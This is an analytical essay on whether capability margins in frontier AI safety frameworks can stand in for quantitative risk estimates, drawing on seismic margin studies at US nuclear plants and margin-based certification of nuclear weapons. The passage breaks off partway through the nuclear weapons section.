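# Can capability margins replace quantitative estimates of catastrophic AI risk?

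## Two ways to decide whether a catastrophe is unlikely enough

A capability margin is the distance between what an AI model can do and the level of ability at which it could help cause a catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or an attack that shuts down a power grid. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, rely on these margins when they decide what to release. Since late 2023 they have published safety frameworks that set out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a test reveals one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the developers' industry body, found no standard definition of a catastrophe, though the frameworks concentrate on severe harm to many people or damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

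The alternative is a quantitative risk estimate, which gives the probability or frequency of a harm, its severity, and the uncertainty in each. Other industries have faced the same choice. Engineers traditionally made structures safe by applying a safety factor to the largest load they had calculated. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) describes how they have increasingly turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which lists accident sequences and computes how often to expect each one and what it would do. AI developers have mostly stayed with margins, largely because nobody yet knows how to make reliable quantitative estimates.

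### Risk, limits and margins

The standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario s then has a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

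R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both give one expected death, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. They preferred to draw a curve showing, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Since the analyst rarely knows the underlying frequencies, they then replaced the single curve with a family of curves. The analyst can use these to find, for instance, a frequency that they are 90% confident the true frequency does not exceed.

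A single number is still handy for comparing options. For deliberate misuse of an AI model, expected harm is the number of attempts N, times the chance q that an attempt succeeds, times the harm h of each success, summed over the ways harm can occur:

Expected harm = N₁q₁h₁ + N₂q₂h₂ + …

Reasoning by margin skips most of this. It starts from a limit, the level of some measured quantity at which engineers or regulators assume that serious harm becomes possible. The margin is the distance between the measured or estimated value and that limit, and its worth depends on the uncertainty in both. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give a simple version from structural design. The engineer multiplies the load S by one factor, divides the resistance R by another, and accepts the design if

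γ_S × S ≤ R / γ_R

with both factors at least 1. The inputs are usually cautious already: a load that 95% of loads stay below, and a strength that 95% of specimens exceed. Toxicologists work in a similar way. They take the highest dose that produced no observed harm in animals and divide it, commonly by ten because people are not mice and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others.

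Suppose a road bridge has a load limit of 60 tonnes and a traffic survey finds that the heaviest lorry using it weighs 40, leaving a margin of 20 tonnes. Corrosion may have weakened the bridge, and the scales may be inaccurate. If the combined error follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, the margin spans four standard deviations, and the chance that the heaviest lorry exceeds what the bridge can bear is about 1 in 30,000. If the standard deviation is 10 tonnes, the chance is about 1 in 44 with the same 20-tonne margin.

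The authority can tell from the margin and its uncertainty whether the traffic it knows about can bring the bridge down, but not how often heavier loads arrive. Two bridges could have identical ratings and identical surveys, with one on a country lane and the other near a port. Lorries above 60 tonnes, which neither survey caught, might reach the country bridge once in 10,000 years and the port bridge once in 20. If every such lorry causes a collapse with five people on the bridge, the expected toll is 0.0005 deaths a year on the lane and 0.25 a year at the port, a 500-fold difference in risk despite the same margin.

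### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In AI policy, "threshold" can mean a limit on any of three quantities, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk, and places stricter duties on their developers. The figure can be forecast before training starts, and anyone with the training records can check it. But training compute is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

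A capability threshold is a limit defined by something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers test for such abilities with capability evaluations, and a model that reaches the threshold needs additional safeguards or stays unreleased. Capability thresholds are the most common kind of limit in developers' frameworks.

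A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, stated either as a probability and a severity or as expected harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

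Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which they defined as a list of scenarios and consequences without likelihoods. A capability threshold captures hazard in this sense. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is far greater in a rowboat than on a liner. Likewise, a model that can explain how to make a pathogen is a hazard, and the risk depends on who wants to make one, what else they would need, and what stands in their way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes current practice because capability thresholds mainly show that harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. In the formula for expected harm, a capability evaluation mainly helps estimate q, the chance of success, and the number of attempts must be estimated from other evidence.

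As with the bridge, both the measurement and the limit in an AI margin are uncertain. Tests may underestimate a model's ability because the testers used weak prompts, poor tools or too small a budget, or because the model did not perform as well as it could; specialists call this under-elicitation. The limit is a judgement about how much help a criminal would need, which is much harder to determine than the strength of a steel beam.

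### Why rare catastrophes leave no usable record

Counting past cases is not a reliable way to estimate how often a rare catastrophe happens. An event expected once in 10,000 years will probably not appear in a century of records, and its absence would be almost as likely if the rate were once in 1,000 years. Nuclear engineers partly get around this by counting more frequent events, such as valve and pump failures, and combining their rates to estimate the likelihood of accident sequences. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI has little comparable data. Numerical estimates of AI risk, where they exist, often come from asking experts. A new model may also fail in ways that earlier ones did not, so a clean record for last year's model is only partial evidence about this year's.

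Testing can stand in for history, but there is a simple limit on how far it goes. Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that one trial passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a perfect run would be a surprising piece of luck. So we look for the value of p at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

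(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The approximation works reasonably well even for small samples. At 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

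*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to surgeons' claims of spotless records in keyhole surgery, which was then new. It looked at published series of appendix and gall bladder removals, none of which had reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000, or even 12 in 100. Several of the series were too small to show much about safety.

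The rule can also be used to calculate how much testing a claim requires. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing by flight testing alone that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion standard would take three billion failure-free flight-hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. No regulator can require that much testing, which is one reason aviation relies on models of how failures combine.

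The result is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such probabilities, which matters when estimating the probability of an attack step by step. The bound can also be too low, which is more worrying for safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly investigators looked whenever they report zero events, and how many patients they followed and for how long. If a test catches only half of the failures that occur, the bound doubles to 6/n.

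For AI, the hardest condition to meet is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts to extract dangerous instructions from a model and every one fails. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that an attempt succeeds, which still allows 3,000 successes if the public makes a million similar attempts. Even this bound is too low, because attacks, unlike failures of aircraft components, are deliberate. Attackers search for a weak point, and once one of them finds it, others can copy the attack, so their attempts are neither independent nor typical of the test.

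### Deciding and sizing

Even so, a decision maker may not need to wait for a probability. Discussions of AI safety often confuse the question of whether a margin can justify a yes-or-no decision with the question of whether it can measure the size of a risk.

A margin can be enough to decide whether a bridge is safe to open, but choosing which of the two bridges to strengthen requires estimates of harm. Suppose the authority knows the strength of both bridges well and installs barriers that reliably stop anything heavier than 40 tonnes. It can open both without estimating how many overweight lorries will turn up, since none will get across. Now suppose there are no barriers, and the authority has money to strengthen only one bridge. The margins are identical, so they give no reason to prefer either, while the estimates of harm favour strengthening the port bridge.

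Clausen and Cantwell treat safety factors as methods for reaching decisions. Their example is the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. A driver who follows it can watch the road without calculating the chance of a crash. The rule works because it was based on knowledge of reaction times, brakes and roughly how often shorter gaps lead to crashes. A margin therefore contains a judgement about probability, which is only as good as the experience behind it. Drivers and bridge builders have a great deal of experience, but developers choosing a safety margin for biological or cyber capabilities have very little. A factor that looks generous can also mislead people who never see it tested. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* describes how high safety factors, together with little information about how structures actually behave, have led some engineers to believe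 that absolute safety is achievable.

Researchers disagree about how much probability can help when experience is thin. For Kaplan and Garrick, a probability measures someone's state of knowledge, so it is always possible to state one, and with insufficient data there is "nothing else one can do but use probability". They would even assign a probability to scenarios nobody has thought of, using the fact that none has yet occurred as evidence. Doorn and Hansson hold that some dangers cannot be given a meaningful probability, and that safety factors are indispensable for these. They value probabilistic assessment mainly for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure achieves. I think this division of labour between probabilities and safety factors is roughly right, but it does not settle what to do about a danger whose probability nobody can estimate well and whose margin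 has run out.

Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A sensible person accepts a risk only for its benefits, and only if the same benefits aren't available at less risk. While a model is well below the level at which it could help anyone cause a catastrophe, that comparison is easy because there is almost no catastrophic risk to weigh. Once the model reaches that level, the company must compare releasing it, restricting it and withholding it, and knowing that the margin is gone isn't enough to determine how much worse one option is than another. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, while still basing most decisions on capability.

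### The eight cases

Each of the following cases concerns a catastrophe too rare or too new for anyone to count how often it happens, so people had to rely heavily on a margin or a probability estimate. Three of the cases come from engineering. The first is earthquake safety at American nuclear plants, where the two methods can be compared directly because engineers have used both, sometimes on the same plant. The second is the certification of nuclear weapons, which must be done without test explosions. The third is the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, where the accident exposed a failure in the reasoning about safety.

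The five AI cases cover the main ways developers, evaluators and lawmakers now handle the same problem. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has based an argument on a margin. Anthropic and OpenAI have applied thresholds for biology and for cyber attacks to successive, increasingly capable models. Researchers have tried to quantify AI-assisted cyber attacks, and the European Union has written a safety margin into its requirements. All eight cases were chosen to show which conditions held when a margin was enough and what was missing when it was not. Because they were selected for this contrast, they are not evidence of how often margins succeed in general.

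## Earthquake margins at American nuclear plants

In 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, asked every operating plant to look for weaknesses that an unusually strong earthquake might expose. Most plants could choose between two methods. A seismic probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often earthquakes will damage the reactor core. A seismic margin assessment estimates how strong an earthquake the plant can almost certainly survive, without estimating how often such earthquakes happen. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, reported in *Methodology and Case Study for Use of Seismic Margin Assessments* (2004) that 61 of the 103 operating units used margins and 39 used a PRA, with one unit counted in both groups because it did both. The other four carried out site-specific reviews.

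Where a plant had both kinds of answer, engineers could later convert its margin into a frequency and check the result against the PRA.

The NRC had a practical reason to want an alternative to PRA. *Regulatory perspective on seismic PRA and margin studies*, a 1987 paper by Vollmer, Shao and two other NRC staff members, reported that estimates of core damage frequency at Millstone 3, a reactor in Connecticut, ranged from 6 to 100 per million years of operation. The estimates differed because the staff had two competing sets of curves for the frequency of strong earthquakes. Vollmer and colleagues thought it extremely difficult, and in some cases misleading, to base decisions on such numbers alone. A margin study avoids this difficulty by leaving out the frequency of earthquakes.

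### From the review earthquake to the weakest component

The NRC and EPRI each developed a margin method, and nearly all the plants that used one chose EPRI's. *An overview of seismic margin assessments for nuclear power plants* (Kennedy, Campbell and Kassawara, 1987) describes the steps of EPRI's method.

The work starts with a review-level earthquake, stronger than the one the plant's designers planned for. For most plants the NRC set it at 0.3 g, a peak ground acceleration of 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity. The designers of Catawba, a plant in South Carolina, had used 0.15 g. Plants in the least seismically active regions only had to be reviewed against their original design earthquake.

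Engineers then choose a "success path", a set of equipment that can shut the reactor down and keep it stable for at least 72 hours. In practice they choose two, one of which must work even with a small leak in the reactor's cooling system, and they assume that the earthquake has cut off power from the grid. They may pick the paths whose margins are easiest to demonstrate and ignore equipment that neither path needs, because a single working path is enough to save the core.

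A team of three to five experienced engineers then screens out types of equipment and structure that have proved rugged at the review level, using tables compiled from past earthquakes and laboratory shaking tests. Below 0.3 g, most reinforced concrete walls in a modern plant need no further study, but masonry walls without external reinforcement always do. Above 0.5 g, almost every structure in the tables needs its own analysis. The panel that developed the NRC's method considered screening most cost-effective below about 0.3 g, because there is less data above that level to support expert judgement.

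The team also walks through the plant to check that the equipment matches the assumptions in the tables. It focuses largely on bolts and anchors, since equipment most often fails by breaking loose. It also looks for hazards that would not appear in drawings, such as a weak wall next to a safety pump. EPRI reports that Catawba's owner replaced a set of batteries for the emergency diesel generators because the original installation did not meet the walkdown criteria.

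The engineers calculate a capacity for whatever remains, using deliberately cautious inputs. They assume a ground motion with a 16% chance of being exceeded in the review earthquake and a material strength that about 95% of specimens exceed. For equipment tested on a shaking table, they divide the level it survived by 1.3, a factor that EPRI later reduced to 1.2. This requires no probability calculations at the plant, which EPRI's *A methodology for assessment of nuclear power plant seismic margin* presents as one of the method's practical advantages. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that the whole job takes three to four person-years for a plant with good design records.

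The last step is to find the weakest component in each path, which sets that path's capacity. The plant's capacity is that of its stronger path, so if one path withstands 0.28 g and the other 0.34 g, the plant withstands 0.34 g. But the two paths usually share their electricity and cooling water. If both depend on a switchboard that withstands only 0.25 g, the plant's capacity is 0.25 g. EPRI found that these shared systems contribute most of the earthquake risk in most PRAs, and that in many cases the second path adds effectively no redundancy.

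### High confidence of a low probability of failure

Engineers cannot know exactly how much shaking will make a switchboard or a wall fail, so they express its capacity as an HCLPF (high confidence of low probability of failure). This is the ground motion at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 5%.

The definition comes from the fragility curve, which gives the probability of failure at each level of shaking. Engineers usually assume that the logarithm of capacity follows a normal curve, so that the probability of failure at ground acceleration a is

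P(a) = Φ( ln(a/A) / b )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, A is the median capacity, at which failure and survival are equally likely, and b is the spread. The spread has two sources. Earthquakes with the same peak acceleration differ in duration and frequency, so identical equipment might survive one and fail in another, and engineers are also unsure of the true value of A. When they combine both sources into a single b, the HCLPF falls close to the point on the curve where the chance of failure is 1%. That point lies 2.33 standard deviations below the median:

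HCLPF = A × exp(−2.33b)

For a plant with an HCLPF of 0.3 g and a spread of 0.4, the median capacity is 0.3 × exp(2.33 × 0.4), or about 0.76 g. The chance of core damage is 1% at 0.3 g, about 15% at 0.5 g and about 75% at 1 g.

In the bridge example, the HCLPF would be a load rating that the engineers had already lowered to allow for their uncertainty about corrosion and the scales. A plant with a median capacity of 0.6 g and a spread of 0.3 also has an HCLPF of 0.3 g, because engineers know its capacity more precisely, which makes up for its lower strength. (Nuclear weapons laboratories handle the same problem by dividing a margin by its uncertainty.) Engineers can find an HCLPF either by deriving the fragility curve or by using the cautious calculation described above. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Assessment of seismic margin calculation methods* tried both on representative components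 and concluded that either was adequate.

Millstone 3 shows how regulators can use HCLPFs to make a decision. In 1982 an earthquake of magnitude 5.75 struck New Brunswick, Canada. Geologists were unsure of its cause, so the NRC could not rule out a similar one near the plant. The designers had used an earthquake of 0.17 g, and the NRC asked the owner to demonstrate capacity up to 0.25 g. Vollmer and colleagues report that, apart from the grid power supply, critical structures and equipment generally had HCLPFs of at least 0.3 g, and that the type of accident contributing most to core damage had an HCLPF of 0.26 g. The staff concluded that the plant had enough margin. They did not have to decide which of the two sets of earthquake frequencies was right, although estimates of core damage based on them differed by a factor of 17. However, the owner took the capacities from a PRA it had already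 done.

### Turning a margin into a frequency

Engineers need a hazard curve to get from an HCLPF to a frequency of core damage. The curve gives the yearly frequency H(*a*) of shaking stronger than *a* at the site. Seismologists build it from the faults in the region, the record of past earthquakes and models of how shaking fades with distance. AI developers have no equivalent curve for attempts at misuse.

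Over a limited range, a hazard curve is roughly a power law with slope K:

H(a) = H(0.3) × (0.3/a)^K

With K = 2.5, earthquakes that produce twice the acceleration are between five and six times rarer. The curve EPRI used for Catawba falls at about this rate between 0.2 g and 0.4 g.

If the plant's exact capacity C were known, core damage would occur as often as shaking exceeded C, which is H(C) times a year. Since the capacity is uncertain, the frequency is the average of H(C) over all the values C might take. For a lognormal capacity, the average of C^(−K) is A^(−K) × exp(½(Kb)²), and therefore

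Annual frequency of core damage = H(A) × exp(½(Kb)²)

The exponential factor is always at least 1 because weak earthquakes are so much more common than strong ones. The chance that a plant is weaker than its median estimate therefore adds more risk than the chance that it is stronger removes.

Suppose the plant with an HCLPF of 0.3 g and a spread of 0.4 is at a site where the yearly chance of shaking above 0.3 g is 1 in 10,000. The chance of shaking above its median capacity of 0.76 g is roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. Since Kb = 1, the correction is exp(0.5), or 1.65, which gives an expected core damage frequency of about 1.6 in 100,000 years. If the same plant were at a site where every level of shaking is ten times rarer, its HCLPF and its margin over the review earthquake would be the same, but the frequency would drop to 1.6 in a million years.

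The spread matters much less. If the HCLPF stays at 0.3 g while b varies from 0.3 to 0.5, the frequency at the first site only falls from 2.3 to 1.2 in 100,000 years. An HCLPF therefore summarizes the plant's contribution to the risk well, and most of what it leaves out depends on the site. EPRI calculated the expected frequency of core damage for a plant with an HCLPF of 0.3 g, using the hazard curves for three real sites. With the same margin, the frequency varied 36-fold, from 9.7 per million years at Catawba to 1.6 at Braidwood in Illinois and 0.27 at River Bend in Louisiana.

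A real conversion needs two refinements. Because margin studies start from a cautious ground motion, EPRI divided the HCLPF by 1.22 before drawing the fragility curve. This would raise the result in the worked example from 1.6 to about 2.6 in 100,000 years. Hazard curves steepen at high accelerations, so EPRI added up the contributions numerically instead of using a single value of K.

Early PRAs show a similar scatter, though less clearly. In a table by Vollmer and colleagues, Zion, Limerick and Seabrook all have an HCLPF of 0.30 g, with estimated core-melt frequencies of 5.7, 5.8 and 23 per million years. Indian Point 2 has a higher HCLPF, 0.34 g, but a far higher estimate of 140. Indian Point 3, on the same site, has an HCLPF of 0.37 g and an estimate of 3.1. A gap that large between adjacent reactors can't be due to earthquake frequency, so it must come from differences in the plants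 or in how analysts modelled them. Vollmer and colleagues advise caution in comparing the figures, some of which may predate repairs.

### Catawba, Surry and Nine Mile Point

Catawba was a trial site for EPRI's margin method in the late 1980s, and its owner later completed a PRA. The margin study put the plant's HCLPF above 0.3 g, and the PRA gave a core damage frequency of 14.6 per million years. EPRI then tried to reproduce that frequency from the margin results, using the same hazard curve.

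The simplest conversion treated the whole plant as one component with an HCLPF of 0.3 g and gave 9.7 per million years, about two-thirds of the PRA's figure. A second, more detailed conversion included thirteen electrical and control components, almost all with an HCLPF of 0.33 g, and a stand-in for everything the engineers had screened out. It assumed that the failure of any one of the thirteen would damage the core, and it gave 59 per million years, four times the PRA's figure.

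Much of the excess came from assuming that the earthquake had cut off grid power, whereas in the PRA the grid had some chance of surviving. When the owner reran the PRA with grid power almost certain to fail, the PRA's estimate rose to 35.5, and the gap narrowed from a factor of 4 to about 1.7. EPRI attributes part of the remaining gap to components that probably had backups, so the plant could have withstood the loss of one. The simple conversion also assumed no grid power, but it left out the many other components that could have failed first. These errors shifted its estimate in opposite directions, which may be why it came closer.

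In *Derivation of Seismic Risk Estimates from Seismic Margin Assessments* (2001), Ravindra and Budnitz reported the same kind of test at two other plants. Nine Mile Point 2, in New York, had both a margin study and a PRA. Surry 1, in Virginia, had only a PRA, so Ravindra and Budnitz extracted from it the results that a margin study would have produced. EPRI's report includes the figures for both plants.

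The weakest structure at Surry was the turbine building, which had an HCLPF of 0.19 g. Its collapse would have led directly to core damage. The PRA gave 8.2 core-damage events per million years, or 9.4 after allowing for screened-out equipment. A model containing only the turbine building and a cooling-water tank gave 11 with a spread of 0.3, and 7.6 with a spread of 0.4. The simplest conversion gave 7.9.

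| Conversion | From the margin (per million years) | From the PRA (per million years) |
|---|---|---|
| Catawba, plant as one component | 9.7 | 14.6 |
| Catawba, any of thirteen components fatal | 59 | 14.6 |
| Surry 1, plant as one component | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| Surry 1, two components | 7.6 to 11 | 9.4 |

The engineers at Nine Mile Point 2 screened at 0.5 g, well above the 0.3 g the NRC required, and found nothing weaker. The conversion gave only 0.25 per million years. Ravindra and Budnitz concluded from this plant that a conversion errs on the safe side if everything passes the screening and operator errors and ordinary breakdowns are unimportant, because engineers calculate the capacities cautiously. EPRI thought the simplest conversion would have given too low a figure there, though by less than a factor of two. EPRI's objection seems sound, because a calculation that counts only one of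 the many things that could break can understate the risk to the plant even if engineers estimate each component's capacity cautiously.

Agreement within a factor of two is impressive for a method that wasn't designed to produce a frequency. But at Catawba both estimates used the same hazard curve, so an error in that curve would have shifted both and left their ratio almost unchanged. The agreement therefore supports the simplified model of the plant but doesn't show that either frequency is right. At Millstone, the choice of hazard curve alone had changed the estimate by a factor of 17.

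Some conversions also relied on earlier PRAs. Richard Sherry, then on the staff of an NRC advisory committee, proposed in 1996 multiplying the HCLPF by 0.78 to allow for operator errors and ordinary breakdowns. His formula gave 18 per million years at Catawba, closer to the PRA's figure than any other conversion. He had chosen both the 0.78 and his value for the spread after reviewing seismic PRAs, so a plant that used his formula instead of doing its own PRA was still relying on PRAs from other plants.

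### What the margin studies missed

The two-component model's total for Surry was about right even though the model left out the grid and the diesel generators. According to the PRA, 32% of the core damage came from accidents in which the earthquake cut off the grid and a diesel generator then failed for some ordinary reason, such as a mechanical fault. Surry was unusually exposed to such accidents because each of its two reactors had, in effect, only its own generator to rely on. The reactors shared a third, but its power ran through a building that was not qualified for earthquakes. A manager working from the model would have had good reason to strengthen the turbine building but no reason to improve the generators.

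Ravindra and Budnitz concluded from Surry that margin studies do not systematically find accidents that combine earthquake damage with an unrelated breakdown or an operator's mistake, so a frequency converted from a margin may omit them too. Analysts applying the weakest-component rule look for equipment that shaking can break, so they would rate a generator as strong if it could survive any plausible earthquake, even if it failed to run one time in ten. The Catawba PRA gave an 11% chance that a given generator would fail to run.

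Margin studies leave out operator error for a similar reason. If a success path requires someone to open a valve or switch to another water supply, the study assumes that they do it. EPRI had Catawba's owner rerun the PRA assuming that operators never failed, and the core damage frequency fell by 24%. The risk from relay chatter, in which shaking makes electrical contacts open and close by themselves, was particularly sensitive to the operators' response. The PRA originally gave them a 10% chance of failing to reset the relays, and raising that to 25% increased the core damage frequency by 27%. Ordinary equipment failures other than those of the diesel generators had a smaller effect at Catawba, about 12%.

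A margin study also can't show which accidents matter most. Catawba's PRA modelled 98 accident sequences, and the top 18 accounted for about 80% of the risk. The largest, at 13%, combined loss of the grid with the failure of a resistor that grounds the diesel generators' electrical system. In the margin study, nearly all the electrical panels had the same HCLPF, 0.33 g, because that figure was based on the level at which engineers had tested them. The tests stopped before anything broke, so the panels' true capacities may have been quite different.

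Without that ranking, it is hard to estimate the effect of changing one component. EPRI lowered the HCLPF of a large water storage tank to 0.15 g in both models of Catawba. The estimated risk of core damage rose by 5% in the PRA and by 41% in the model built from margins, which wrongly treated loss of the tank as enough on its own to cause core damage. Weakening three pieces of electrical equipment raised the risk by 75% in the PRA and by 55% in the margin-based model. An owner with only the margin-based model would therefore have overestimated the importance of the tank and underestimated that of the electrical equipment.

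The same problem affects comparisons between plants. Because most engineers stopped analysing a component once it passed at 0.3 g, many plants could report only that their HCLPF was above 0.3 g. The PRAs from the same programme gave core damage frequencies from 0.19 to 59 per million years, a 300-fold range. The PRA results would be far easier for a regulator to use when deciding which plants to inspect first.

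A margin study also leaves out the severity of an accident. A success path either prevents core damage or doesn't, so the study has no explicit way to distinguish an accident that stays inside the containment building from one that quickly releases a large amount of radioactive material.

These omissions mattered little for the margin method's original purpose of finding weak points. Ravindra and Budnitz thought the method did this very well, and they considered its results fully adequate for many later uses. The omissions became a problem when owners wanted to justify changes to their plants. Guidance that the NRC issued in 1998 let an owner support a change by showing that it would add less than one core-damage event per million years. An HCLPF can't show this because it doesn't include an estimate of how often core damage would occur.

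Ravindra and Budnitz proposed using the conversion as a first filter. If it gives less than one core-damage event per million years, earthquakes contribute little to the plant's risk and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, engineers would build a small PRA around the weakest components, typically fewer than twenty, and add the relevant breakdowns and operator errors. EPRI agreed that a simplified PRA was the practical approach, but doubted that the filter would let many plants skip it. At most sites, an HCLPF of 0.3 g converts to more than one core-damage event per million years.

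### Reactor designs without a site

For new reactors, the NRC uses margins because it cannot calculate a frequency. A manufacturer can have a standard design certified before anyone chooses a site, and without a site there is no hazard curve. A traditional margin study would not work either, because there is no finished plant to walk through. *Guidance on Probabilistic-Risk-Assessment-Based Seismic Margin Assessments for New Reactors* (Xu, 2011) describes the compromise the NRC adopted in 1993.

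The manufacturer builds the accident model that a seismic PRA would need, including ordinary breakdowns and operator actions. Analysts then find an HCLPF, rather than a frequency, for each sequence of failures that could lead to core damage or breach the containment. If a sequence requires two components to fail, the stronger one sets its HCLPF, because the accident can't happen while that one holds. The plant's HCLPF is the lowest among the sequences, and it must be at least 1.67 times the peak acceleration of the design earthquake. A reactor designed for 0.3 g would need an HCLPF of about 0.5 g.

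This PRA-based margin analysis fixes several of the faults found at Surry and Catawba. Because it starts from everything that could go wrong, rather than from one or two ways of keeping the plant safe as EPRI's method does, it can include generator failures and operator errors. It still can't give the frequency of core damage. With K = 2.5, a plant with an HCLPF at 1.67 times the design earthquake will suffer core damage about 3.6 times less often than one with an HCLPF equal to the design earthquake, but the actual frequency depends on the site.

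A company that wants to build the reactor must update the analysis for its chosen site, including dangers such as unstable slopes or soil that liquefies when shaken. It must show that the plant's HCLPF is at least 1.67 times the site's reference ground motion. If the plant falls short, Xu explains, the company can either strengthen the components responsible or combine the fragility of the accident sequences with the site's hazard curve to show that the resulting risk is acceptably low. The NRC reviews these risk arguments case by case. Before loading fuel, the owner must also check that the finished plant has the capacity calculated in the analysis.

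A company can therefore get approval by showing a large enough margin. It needs a probability estimate only if the margin is too small and it would rather not strengthen the plant. This approach depends on being able to get a hazard curve once a site has been chosen.

### Where the two methods stand now

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Seismic Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), an opinion by specialists from its member countries, judges seismic PRA mature enough to analyse the risk of core damage and radioactive releases. It acknowledges most of the problems that made the NRC wary in the 1980s. Hazard curves still extrapolate from short records to very rare earthquakes, and in regions such as Europe large earthquakes often occur on faults that nobody had recognised as active. A thorough hazard study can take years, and few experts have the training to do one.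 Analysts also struggle to predict how operators will behave in a damaged control room after a severe shock, and commonly use increased error rates from ordinary accidents.

Its answer to the argument for margins is that most of these uncertainties affect any seismic safety evaluation, and that a PRA at least tracks them explicitly. This answer is right for decisions that depend on how often earthquakes happen. It is less persuasive for a case like Millstone, where the NRC wanted to know whether the plant could survive one particular earthquake and could answer that without determining how often such an earthquake would occur.

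The margin calculation is now part of the PRA. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the conservative HCLPF calculation among the standard ways to estimate a component's fragility. It takes more work than using generic data but less than a full analysis. Analysts can start with a quick method, run the PRA, and then do detailed work only on the components that contribute most to the risk. Some countries also use probabilistic methods to set a site's design earthquake, so a margin defined as a fixed multiple of that earthquake already reflects some information about earthquake frequency.

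The agency also wants analysts to include the fires and floods that an earthquake can cause. It cites Fukushima Daiichi, which flooded in the tsunami set off by the 2011 earthquake. A plant can have a high HCLPF for ground shaking and still flood when water comes over its sea wall.

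## Certifying nuclear weapons without test explosions

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons with explosions in the early 1990s, but the government still needs to know whether the weapons in its stockpile would work. Three laboratories assess them every year: Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, which engineers most of the other parts. According to Helton's *Quantification of margins and uncertainties*, the laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the stockpile, began to develop a common method in 2001. Quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) compares the distance between a weapon's expected performance and the point of failure with the uncertainty in that distance. Failure usually means that a weapon does not work, rather than that it explodes by accident, but the laboratories have to judge it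 without full-scale tests, as AI developers do with catastrophic misuse.

Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues reviewed the method in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005) for JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. They considered the data from past nuclear tests too thin for statistical analysis and thought that resuming tests would not change this. The United States had carried out about 1,000 underground tests, but few of them bore on any one function of a given type of weapon, and the instruments mostly recorded overall results such as yield (the energy released). Sandia is better placed to use statistical analysis because it can often test whole components in large numbers.

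### Gates, margins and M/U

Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a petrol engine. The fuel in a cylinder ignites only if the spark delivers enough energy. Well above the minimum, a slightly weaker spark makes almost no difference to the energy released, but near the minimum it may not ignite the fuel at all. A curve of energy released against spark energy is therefore steep near the minimum, and engineers call this steep part a cliff. They usually estimate the effect of an error by multiplying a small change in the input by the slope of the curve, but this method misses the cliff if they measure the slope on the flat part. In QMU, they therefore treat ignition as a gate that the engine either passes or doesn't, and estimate how far the spark's energy is from the minimum.

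The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 evaluation that Congress had requested, gives the definitions. A performance gate is the range of values that some measured quantity must reach for the system to succeed, and the threshold is the value it must exceed. If V is the best estimate of the quantity at the low end of its operating range, and T is the best estimate of the threshold, the margin is

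M = V − T

The uncertainty U is how far the true value might be below V plus how far the true threshold might be above T. The laboratories then calculate the ratio M/U.

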